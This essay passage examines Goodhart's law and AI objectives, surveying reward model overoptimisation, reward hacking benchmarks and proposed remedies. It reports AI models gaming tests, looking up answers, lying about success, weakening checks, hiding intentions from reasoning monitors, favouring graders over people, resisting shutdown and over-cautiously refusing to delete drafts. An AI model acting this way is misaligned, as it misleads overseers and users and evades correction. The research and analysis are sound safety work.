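People may be able to justify caution even if they disagree about what matters. The parents in the earlier example count a point of tested skills (x) as worth between half a point and two points of off-test skills (y). At (3, 3) the school has resources to spare, so it can raise x to about 3.58 without cutting anything, and every parent approves. After that, raising x means giving up y, at a rate that starts at 1.5 points of y per point of x and keeps rising. Parents who count the two equally, or count x for less, want to stop there. Those who count x double are happy to continue until the rate reaches 2, at about (3.74, 2.74). All the parents therefore want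 the school to stop with x between 3.58 and 3.74, well short of 4.25. This argument would be less helpful if the rate stayed at 1.5, because some parents would then approve every further increase in x and others none.

Delay is a more serious problem, as Neth acknowledges. Suppose the head adds two hours of practice each year, but the effects on education show only after three years. Under Armstrong's V, the first fall happens at twelve hours, in the sixth year. The head sees it in the ninth year, when practice is up to eighteen hours and V has dropped from its peak of 10 to 2. If the head added one hour a year instead, V would have dropped only to 6 by the time the first fall was visible. So the safe speed depends on how long the effects take to appear, which the head may not know.

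Neth also objects that people may not know why things are getting worse. A flu epidemic could set pupils back in a year when the extra practice was helping, and the head would end a good programme. A new library could also hide the damage done by a bad programme. The city could avoid much of this problem by changing the hours in half its schools and comparing them with the rest. It would still have to wait for the effects to appear, and someone would have to judge which group had done better.

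Neth thinks stopping when things get worse is a plausible remedy in public policy, though laws and institutions may keep a programme going after it has failed. For AI, the same remedy would mean letting a system maximise a proxy and switching it off when people notice harm, which works only if the system allows it. Some evidence suggests that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks that making systems accept shutdown is probably easier than building the best proxy for every situation.

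Harm also becomes harder to notice as a system grows. A head can walk the corridors and get a fair idea of whether the school is improving, but Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that getting the overall "vibe" without numbers becomes harder at larger scales. A minister responsible for 20,000 schools would have to rely on something like inspection grades, and schools can prepare for inspectors just as they prepare for tests. The grades would probably stay more reliable than marks if they were used only to decide when to stop, because a school that had passed would gain nothing from a higher grade. A school about to fail would still have every reason to fake a pass.

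## What stands in for the true objective in experiments on AI systems?

Researchers need two measures of success to observe Goodhart's law in an AI system. The system optimizes one, and the researchers use the other to judge whether its results have become worse. Nobody has the true objective, V, so researchers choose something they trust more than the proxy. They have used larger models, human judgement, the obvious goal of a game, direct checks and written rules, and each choice supports a different conclusion.

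### A model in place of people

Companies train language models partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. It would have required a very large number of human comparisons to measure carefully what happens when this training goes too far.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by replacing the people with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), called it the gold model, and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these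 labels and kept the rest for testing.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the new policy had moved from the original one by KL divergence, and called its square root d. They set the original policy's average gold score at zero and found that the gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

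best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly they reverse. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives a d of 2 and a gold score of 1, its peak. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives a d of 3, and the gold score falls to 0.75 while the proxy score keeps rising.

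Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they later tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance.

This is good evidence for the decline claim with the gold score as V. The gold model produced the labels, so they contain no errors relative to V, and any decline must come from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold scores. But the gold model is itself a proxy. It was trained on human comparisons, and people may have picked answers that only appeared to be what they wanted. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they don't capture this gap between labels and human intent. If the gold model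 scored long answers too highly, for example, a proxy that did the same would count as accurate.

A larger gold model is still only a stand-in for the true objective. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. This helps engineers decide how far to optimise for a given amount of data, but the gain is still measured by another model's score.

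Human judgements are a better-grounded standard for a product meant to please people. In a post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI treats human preferences as the true objective and a reward model as the proxy. In tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI could typically use reinforcement learning to reach a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall, so the rise and fall also appears when people are the standard. OpenAI adds that human preferences can fail to measure what we really care about, but sets that problem aside.

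### When people are fooled

Human preferences can fail as a stand-in for the true objective. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a simulated claw that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball and instead learned to fool the human observer by hovering in front of it. The observer approved, but hardly anyone would conclude that the claw had succeeded. Whether it was holding the ball is a fact that a second camera could check, and the observer would presumably withdraw the approval after seeing the other view.

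The better standard can also be a new set of cases. Rogero describes a system that learned to identify pneumonia from chest scans partly by recognising scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Doctors have good reason to trust its results on the unfamiliar scans more, because they want to know whether a patient has pneumonia, and recognising one hospital's scans doesn't help when the system is used at another.

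These corrections are convincing because people can check the answers to both questions. Whether a school should spend more time on music can't be checked this way, even with a better camera angle.

### The obvious point of a game

Sometimes researchers don't need a second measurement, because what the designers wanted is obvious. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a place where it could circle and repeatedly collect the same three power-ups. The boat kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race, but it got a high score. If asked beforehand, the programmers would have said they wanted the boat to finish quickly.

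An agent trained to maximise its score in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks, became very good at the game. The score was still an imperfect proxy. Bricks further back are worth more points, so an agent might aim for those first even if a person would rather clear the screen sooner. But the agent could only move the paddle, and it couldn't earn a very high score that way while playing badly. The harm in CoastRunners came from a bad strategy that was available and well rewarded, so comparing the two games' scoring rules alone wouldn't have predicted it.

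Evident intent is a clear guide in extreme cases but is less useful in close ones. It is enough to show that the burning boat is a failure, but it may not settle whether a fast, reckless lap is better than a slower, clean one. Rogero describes a fault in ChatGPT that was also hard to judge from a single example. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning these creatures excessively. One goblin in an answer might be charming, so people could be sure that something had gone wrong only after seeing goblins in many answers.

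### Tests that contradict the task

Researchers can also decide in advance which of two standards takes priority. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks whose instructions and tests contradict each other. For example, the instructions might ask for a list sorted from smallest to largest, while the test accepts only the reverse order. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that any agent that passes must have exploited the tests, so an honest agent fails.

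Anthropic has tested its own models on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45% and 37.5%. The discouraging prompt didn't help Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, where it hacked 24% of the time without the prompt and 31.6% with it.

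When a task's tests contradict its instructions, passing the tests proves that an agent cheated only if the instructions take priority. In ordinary work the tests may take priority, because a test can record what a customer needs after the written description has gone out of date. An agent that followed the test would then be doing the right thing. The designers of an impossible task can rule this out because they created the contradiction themselves. They can be certain that an agent that passes broke its instructions, even though no real customer needs the result.

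### What the user didn't say

Real instructions are rarely complete. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) treat a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intention as the true objective. The intention includes things the user never mentioned, such as alternatives they had already rejected. If a user asks an agent to maximise test coverage, which is the share of a program's code that its tests run, the agent could write tests that run every line without checking anything. The user never ruled this out but would almost certainly object.

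The experiment in the paper uses existing labels, though, and doesn't measure anyone's intention. Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector on Terminal-Wrench, a public dataset that labels each run as a hack or not. The dataset's creators produced the hacks by telling agents to look for them. With the threshold set so that 5% of honest runs raised a false alarm, the detector caught 83% of the hacks. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, it caught about 9%.

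The researchers also searched for short sequences of text that would fool the detector. The detector gave one such sequence a 0.3% probability of being a hack, and changing a single word or word fragment raised the probability to 87.7%. So an agent trained to satisfy the detector might well find ways around it. The detector stands in for the labels, which stand in for users' intentions.

### What counts as cheating in the newest models?

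Most of the recent measurements concern agents that write software or hack into computers as a test of skill. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, published in June 2025 by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted cases where a model raised its score by changing the tests or scoring code, finding an existing answer, or exploiting some other loophole. Luo and colleagues report that METR found such behaviour in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, perhaps because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. Asking the model to behave well didn't reliably prevent this. In a METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

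A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. They differ more than twentyfold only because of how METR treated the cheating.

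The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating by what a task permits. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The model may hack that system, but hacking the computer that runs the test counts as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat. AISI used a language model to search the records, and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified. When staff asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's definition doesn't require deceptive intent, and AISI says that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

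Luo and colleagues do require intent. They count an undeserved pass as a hack only if the agent knowingly used a concrete way to bypass or deceive the test, and affected or meant to affect its grade. One agent wrote the seven tests that a task had asked for but put them in the wrong file. It shouldn't have passed, but they didn't count this as a hack. They did count it as a hack when another agent, which had been given the first six characters of the correct answer, made up a constant that produced a matching result.

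Careful people can disagree about such cases. Two members of the team independently sorted 39 runs into honest passes, hacks and other undeserved passes. They agreed on 31, and the same person was stricter on all of the other eight. The team's automated judges matched all 31 agreed verdicts, but their accuracy on those eight is undefined until someone decides which person was right.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave agents 20 difficult programming tasks from real projects. Gui removed the later versions of the code that contained the solutions and blocked the internet, but nearly every model still searched for the solutions, and some searched the whole disk. Gui had to decide what counted as hacking. These searches did, but a model that remembered the solution from training was counted as honest, because it already had that knowledge when the task began.

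This is sensible if the question is whether the agent stayed within bounds. But a run that stays within bounds may rely on a remembered solution, which is no better evidence than a stolen one that the agent can solve new problems. Gui notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, because models may have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination.

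How much hacking a study finds depends on the setting as much as on the definition. Gui found no clear hacking by Claude Opus 4.8, whose one suspicious search was in a task that called for inspecting the installed software. But Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, judged that a version of the same model had retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successful solutions. Cursor used a public benchmark, and many of the agents had looked up the official solution.

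Newer models have much lower rates on several tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, Luo and colleagues found that most hacks involved finding the official solution in a project's version history. OpenAI tests whether a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is hard or impossible, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the results. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents exploit weaknesses in scoring instead of doing the task, and published its results on 1 December 2026, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. The table's low figure for Gray Swan's test appears in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the high one in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

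| Test | What counts as a hack | A low rate | A high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Knowingly bypassing or deceiving the test to affect the grade | GPT-6 Astra, 0% | Claude Fable 5, 73% |
| OpenAI's scope test | Going beyond the assigned scope | GPT-6 Astra, 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 48.2% |
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

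The rows can't be compared with one another. The first, for example, covers only tasks that the models passed, and counts a task if any passing attempt was a hack. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the count. Luo and colleagues checked how much this mattered by comparing Claude Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, on the 36 tasks that both had passed. The rate fell from 67% to 11%, so the improvement was real in these runs. They don't attribute it to better alignment, because the agents' access to the internet and to version histories differed between sets of runs.

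Tests like these also differ from everyday use. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce studied real coding sessions, looking for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### Could the standard be final?

A low hacking rate is reassuring only if the test catches most hacks. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment tests are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. One model in Gui's study reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and then looked for the solution.

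The hacking rate is therefore also a proxy, and training can make it unreliable. Rogero describes work in which researchers monitored the reasoning that models wrote while solving problems, then made the monitor's output part of the training reward. The models could learn to keep hacking while hiding their intentions in the written reasoning. The researchers knew this because they trusted the record of the models' actions more than the written reasoning.

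Researchers can run some experiments without deciding which measure is better. In one that Rogero describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave o3 different beliefs about what people wanted and what the automated grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. This is evidence about which measure the model pursues. Someone who thought the grader had better judgement than the people could accept that evidence and still approve of o3's behaviour.

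When researchers judge that things got worse, they usually have a good reason to trust one measure over the other. For example, the gold model produced the labels, a second camera can show where the ball is, or the designers of an impossible task planted the contradiction. These reasons support a comparison between two measures, and someone can accept them whether or not they believe that people have a true objective.

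An experiment can show that a standard isn't final by finding a case where people trust something else more, as the claw experiment did for human approval. Failing to find such a case doesn't prove that the standard is final, because it might only mean that nobody has yet optimised hard enough or checked the results in the right way.

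## How can an AI system's objective be specified when the standard is unsettled?

Engineers have to give a system some objective before anyone knows whether the standard behind it is final. Neth presents their position as a dilemma. A broad utility function, which responds to everything that matters, could be right, but nobody can write it down. Engineers can easily write a narrow one that responds only to marks or money, but under plausible conditions, maximising it for long enough will make things worse. Neth thinks the problem is more serious for AI because training applies a lot of optimisation pressure and a single system may be used worldwide.

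Neth compares this to an old dispute about learning from experience. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap built a formal logic for such learning, and Nelson Goodman objected that its results depend on which words one treats as basic. Let "grue" mean green if first examined before 2030, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but someone who concludes that all emeralds are green will predict a different colour for one first examined in 2031 than someone who concludes that all are grue. Carnap agreed that his logic needed a further theory of how to apply it. Decision theory has the same gap, since its mathematics works equally well for any utility function.

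### Consistent preferences and changing proxies

Requiring a system to have consistent preferences, instead of writing a function for it, is not enough, since a head teacher who always prefers the higher average mark already has consistent preferences. We could also require the system to learn people's preferences, but Neth replies that learning someone's consistent preferences amounts to learning their utility function, which is no easier than building a good proxy. If people's preferences have the gaps that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, there is no single function to learn.

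Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the value a small increase in it would add, divided by the resources that increase would use. At each stage, the designer gives the robot a proxy that covers only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. In their example of a recommendation website, limited resources mean that the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. At the start, putting slightly more resources into revenue adds three times as much value as putting them into diversity, so the first proxy can cover those two. The table shows the results if the robot maximizes each proxy before the designer replaces it.

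| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Proxy covers revenue and diversity | 4.90 | 4 | 4.90 | 6 | 19.80 |
| Proxy covers quality and well-being | 4.90 | 5.10 | 4.90 | 5.10 | 19.996 |

Further rounds would bring V to its maximum of 20, whereas maximising revenue and quality throughout would have reduced it to about 14.1.

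This works only if the robot leaves the other features alone. Otherwise it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that switching it off immediately is then the best protection against the worst case. If the robot never wastes resources, a proxy made of the most sensitive features helps, but only near the present state, so the designer has to replace the proxy before the robot changes the world very much.

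Neth objects that the scheme needs measurements that people used a proxy because they lacked. Different features matter at different times, so the designer must be able to measure all of them, including well-being. The definition of sensitivity also uses V, and checking that a robot has left a feature alone requires measuring that feature.

The objection is right about the features, but it slightly overstates how much of V the designer needs. To take a small step in the right direction, the designer only needs to know which improvements people would most and least want for the same money. Users of a website might be able to say this without being able to put a number on the whole site. Some would have no answer, though, and nobody can promise them a little more well-being without knowing how much they have now.

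Neth still accepts that people can sometimes do better by replacing a proxy once they see its faults. For example, when an AI system passes a test of intelligence and sceptics propose a harder one, others accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks the change is often reasonable, because the test was only a proxy for intelligence. But the sceptics must have some idea of intelligence apart from the test, or they couldn't recognise the test's faults.

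### The stated reward as evidence

Engineers could also keep the proxy but stop the system from optimizing it exactly as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her test maps contain no lava, and she doesn't think of it. A robot that optimized her reward as written might later drive into lava.

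The robot starts with a probability for each reward function that Alice might really want. It assumes that the reward she wrote probably led to good behaviour on her test maps, as judged by the reward she really wanted. Suppose the candidates differ only in whether crossing lava costs 10 points, costs nothing or earns 10. Her test maps had no lava, so all three candidates produce the same behaviour on them, and the reward she wrote is not evidence for one over another. It is good evidence about how she values grass, which was on the maps.

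The robot then plans for the worst of the candidate objectives it still considers possible. If crossing lava would save 3 points' worth of time but might lose 10 points, the robot goes around. In simulations, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

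Planning for the worst case also depends on where zero is set. Suppose one candidate reward gives route A 5 points and route B 2, while another gives A 1 and B 3. B's worst score is 2 and A's is 1, so the robot takes B. If scores are instead measured relative to A, the routes rank the same under each candidate, but A scores 0 on both while B scores −3 on one and 2 on the other, so the robot takes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and got their best results by using the robot's average behaviour on the training maps. The robot's choice therefore depends on a standard besides Alice's reward, namely which behaviour it should fall back on when it is unsure.

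*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) builds similar caution into learning. The method divides an action's estimated value by one plus a penalty for disagreement, both among several learned estimates and among people who rate the action. For example, an action worth 10 with a penalty of 4 scores 2, while an action worth 4 with a penalty of 0.25 scores 3.2, so the system chooses the second. In a simulated grid with traps that gave a high reward, a standard learner visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's system visited them 274 times. Singha's system also had a lower average reward, 1.2 compared with about 166. Singha intended this because avoiding the traps meant giving up their rewards, but reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, so the average doesn't show how often the system reached it.

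The zero point matters here too. If the two actions were worth −10 and −4 and the penalties stayed the same, they would score −2 and −3.2, and the system would choose the worse and more disputed one. Singha also assumes that large errors in the reward come with large disagreement. This assumption can fail when everyone makes the same mistake. If ten people had watched the simulated claw through the same camera, they might all have agreed that it was holding the ball.

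Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the written reward instead of discounting it. They train a policy on the reward, pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy, and collect judgements about which of each pair is better. They then train a neural network to produce a correction that is added to the reward, and repeat the cycle. The correction is meant to leave the reward unchanged where it already ranked a pair correctly and to fix it elsewhere, preferably by lowering the score of the worse behaviour. The repaired rewards produced better results than the reference policy in all four simulated tasks, which included controlling traffic and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. In the insulin task, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse. The judgements came from each simulator's true reward, so V was already specified in these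 experiments.

### Evidence about what?

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption, shared across this research, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. If no true reward V exists, that assumption is false, but a system can still collect evidence and become confident.

Suppose parents favour more art when a question begins by mentioning happiness, and more test practice when it begins by mentioning jobs. The system assumes that they have one fixed preference and report it correctly 60% of the time. It starts with even odds. If 6 of the first 10 questions mention happiness and the other 4 mention jobs, it will put the odds at 2.25 to 1 that parents prefer art. After 100 questions in the same proportions, the odds will be more than 3,000 to 1, which is near certainty about a fixed preference that the parents don't have. If 60 of the 100 questions had mentioned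 jobs instead, the odds would have been just as high for test practice.

A better system would detect the effect of the wording, but it would still have to decide which wording to trust. Repairing a reward has a similar limit. If a man chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, any repaired reward that depends only on the drink will contradict at least one of his choices.

The problem gets worse if the system can affect the answers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, consider an agent that learns its reward function while already optimising for it. Suppose such an agent runs the survey and finds it easier to raise marks than to improve art lessons. If the survey's result becomes its objective, the agent can secure the easier objective by wording the survey around jobs, so that parents favour marks. If it instead treats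 the parents' preference as a fixed fact, it gains nothing by choosing the wording, because the wording can't change that fact. So even designers who doubt that V exists may have a practical reason to build a system that treats it as fixed.

### When no feedback is final

A system that is uncertain about V needs a method for learning about it, and that method could be wrong too. Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* says this may be the same problem one level up. If the system learns its method, it needs a method for learning methods, and so on. Demski proposes that the system should be able to learn at every level and treat every piece of feedback and every scoring rule as open to correction.

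The proposal is inspired mainly by how people learn a language. As Jérémy summarises it in a review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, people learn English even though nobody knows all its rules and the rules they can state don't fit perfectly. Children also hear plenty of mistakes and learn not to copy all of them.

In the school example, a system might first take every parent's complaint at face value, then learn that complaints in exam week are mostly about stress and reinterpret the ones it already has. People could also object to how it reached a conclusion, even if they accepted the conclusion. For example, they could tell it never to word a survey to get a convenient answer. People can't give separate feedback about every level, so a lesson learned at one level, such as a preference for simple explanations, has to carry over to the others.

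The part of an AI system that handles corrections must itself be open to correction. Demski therefore rejects having a second system judge the first one's reasoning, because people couldn't correct the second system's reasoning, which could be just as bad. The requirement is hard to express mathematically, since how much the system trusts an idea may depend on how much it trusts that same idea. Demski tried to build a system that meets it from layers of quantilizers but, according to Jérémy, concluded that it couldn't properly reinterpret feedback.

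A correction still needs something that makes it an improvement rather than just a change. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* relies on people's ability to point out that something is wrong without having a utility function for what they want. People use the same ability when they reject a policy that scores well on an index of the good society. This ability doesn't require V, but people who use it may not all reach the same conclusions. Jérémy warns that systems that examine themselves may also reach different conclusions, and that the result could depend heavily on where they start.

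Jérémy also doubts that language has a single standard to learn, because journalists and novelists follow different norms. This seems less damaging than the worry about starting points, because an editor who knows whether a text is a news report or a novel can improve it by the appropriate standard. But "better" then has to be relative to a purpose, and the parents' problem was that they disagreed about the purpose of the school.

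One partial test is whether people accept a change both before and after it takes effect. Correcting "teh" to "the" passes. Bob's AI system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, and that change fails because he would have refused it beforehand. But if Bob had refused piano lessons because he knew he would hate the first one, the test would also rule out the lessons, even if he would have come to love the rest. Allowing the lessons but not the conspiracy theories requires a standard for which changes people may reasonably come to welcome only afterwards, and people will disagree about some cases.

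### Caring without searching for the highest score

These designs all try to keep errors in an objective from causing disasters. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that imperfect values often don't lead to disaster anyway. He wrote the argument as an imaginary dialogue in 2022 and later called its presentation somewhat confused.

Turner begins with a raffle in which the winner may choose one prize. One prize is a book worth 10 points, which the winner can value to within about 1 point. The others are widgets worth 1 point each, and the winner's estimates of their value are typically off by about 4 points. With ten widgets, a winner who takes the prize with the highest estimate ends up with a widget about 13% of the time. With a thousand widgets, this happens more than 99% of the time, because the winner will almost certainly overestimate at least one of them enough to rank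 it above the book.

This is the optimiser's curse again, which people often use to argue that a powerful system will magnify any flaw in its values. Turner tests the argument on his wish for his brother to have a good life by the brother's own standards. His idea of those standards is surely imperfect, so if the argument were right, a much wiser and more powerful Turner would bring about a future that his brother deeply regretted. Turner finds this plainly false, because he can imagine facing such choices and knows he would turn them down. He accepts that rating a trillion plans and taking the top one would be dangerous, but because he knows this, he wouldn't choose that way.

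The critic in the dialogue, modelled on the AI researcher Eziezer Yudkowsky, answers that people care for their relatives because they evolved to do so over countless generations. Turner replies that this explains where the caring came from, but not how it works or why it survives in a world so unlike the one it evolved in. The critic also suggests that people don't search hard enough to find the worst errors, and that AI systems won't think like people. Turner asks what "hard enough" means, and why anyone should expect future systems to search in that way.

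The point about search is stronger than Turner allows. A flaw in a system's reward can matter even if the system never compares a trillion plans, because training can do the searching. The boat in CoastRunners learned to go in circles because it tried things and training reinforced whatever raised the score. It didn't have to imagine the plan first and rate it highly. What Turner imagines is also limited evidence about a far more intelligent Turner, and he concedes that people may find it hard to become more intelligent while keeping their values. His example does show that caring about someone imperfectly need not end badly. But it still has a standard, which is whether his brother would regret the result, and that standard can guide Turner without either brother writing it down or giving it a number.

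### Standards in ordinary language

AI companies can tell language models what they want in words. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, describe in ordinary language how each company wants its models to behave.

Words have some advantages over numbers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences miss the "thick" content of human values. Calling an action "cruel", for example, both describes and condemns it. A ranking might show that parents prefer a strict teacher to a cruel one, but not why, so it would give little help in judging a new punishment. Someone who understands what "cruel" means could judge the punishment straight away.

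Listeners also understand more than the literal meaning of a sentence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret "some of the apples are red", which usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In the same way, a head teacher who reads "raise the average mark" in a letter from the city will not conclude that stealing the answers is acceptable, because the city left out a ban on stealing only because it assumed it didn't need one.

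A written standard has to deal with conflicts between the letter of an instruction and its intent. An agent that always follows the letter may write tests that check nothing when asked to maximise test coverage, while one that always follows its own idea of the intent may refuse to delete old drafts because it has decided that the user will miss them. A sensible rule might be to follow the intent when it is obvious and ask when it isn't, but no rule can list every obvious case. The agent must therefore rely on its trained sense of what the user would object to.

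Training can also turn a written standard back into a number. A company might have people or another model grade the system's answers against the standard, then train the system to get high grades. The grade is a proxy for what the standard means, and the system may learn to get high grades in ways that the people who wrote it would dislike. Writing the standard in good English doesn't prevent this, but it gives people a text to cite when they think a grade is wrong.

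People can also revise a document without first agreeing on a complete theory of what they want. Suppose a school forbids teachers to touch pupils, and then a pupil chokes on a sweet. Almost everyone will agree that a teacher should help, and therefore that the rule needs an exception for emergencies, without knowing what the perfect rulebook would say. If the exception causes trouble, they can change it again.

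A sentence about how to divide the week between art and test practice is harder to revise this way. The parents disagree about the cases themselves, so no example will show all of them that the new wording is better. The city can still hold a vote or let schools differ, and parents who dislike the result may accept it because they think the procedure was fair. A system that follows the new wording would then do what the parents decided, which may not be what any of them thinks is best.
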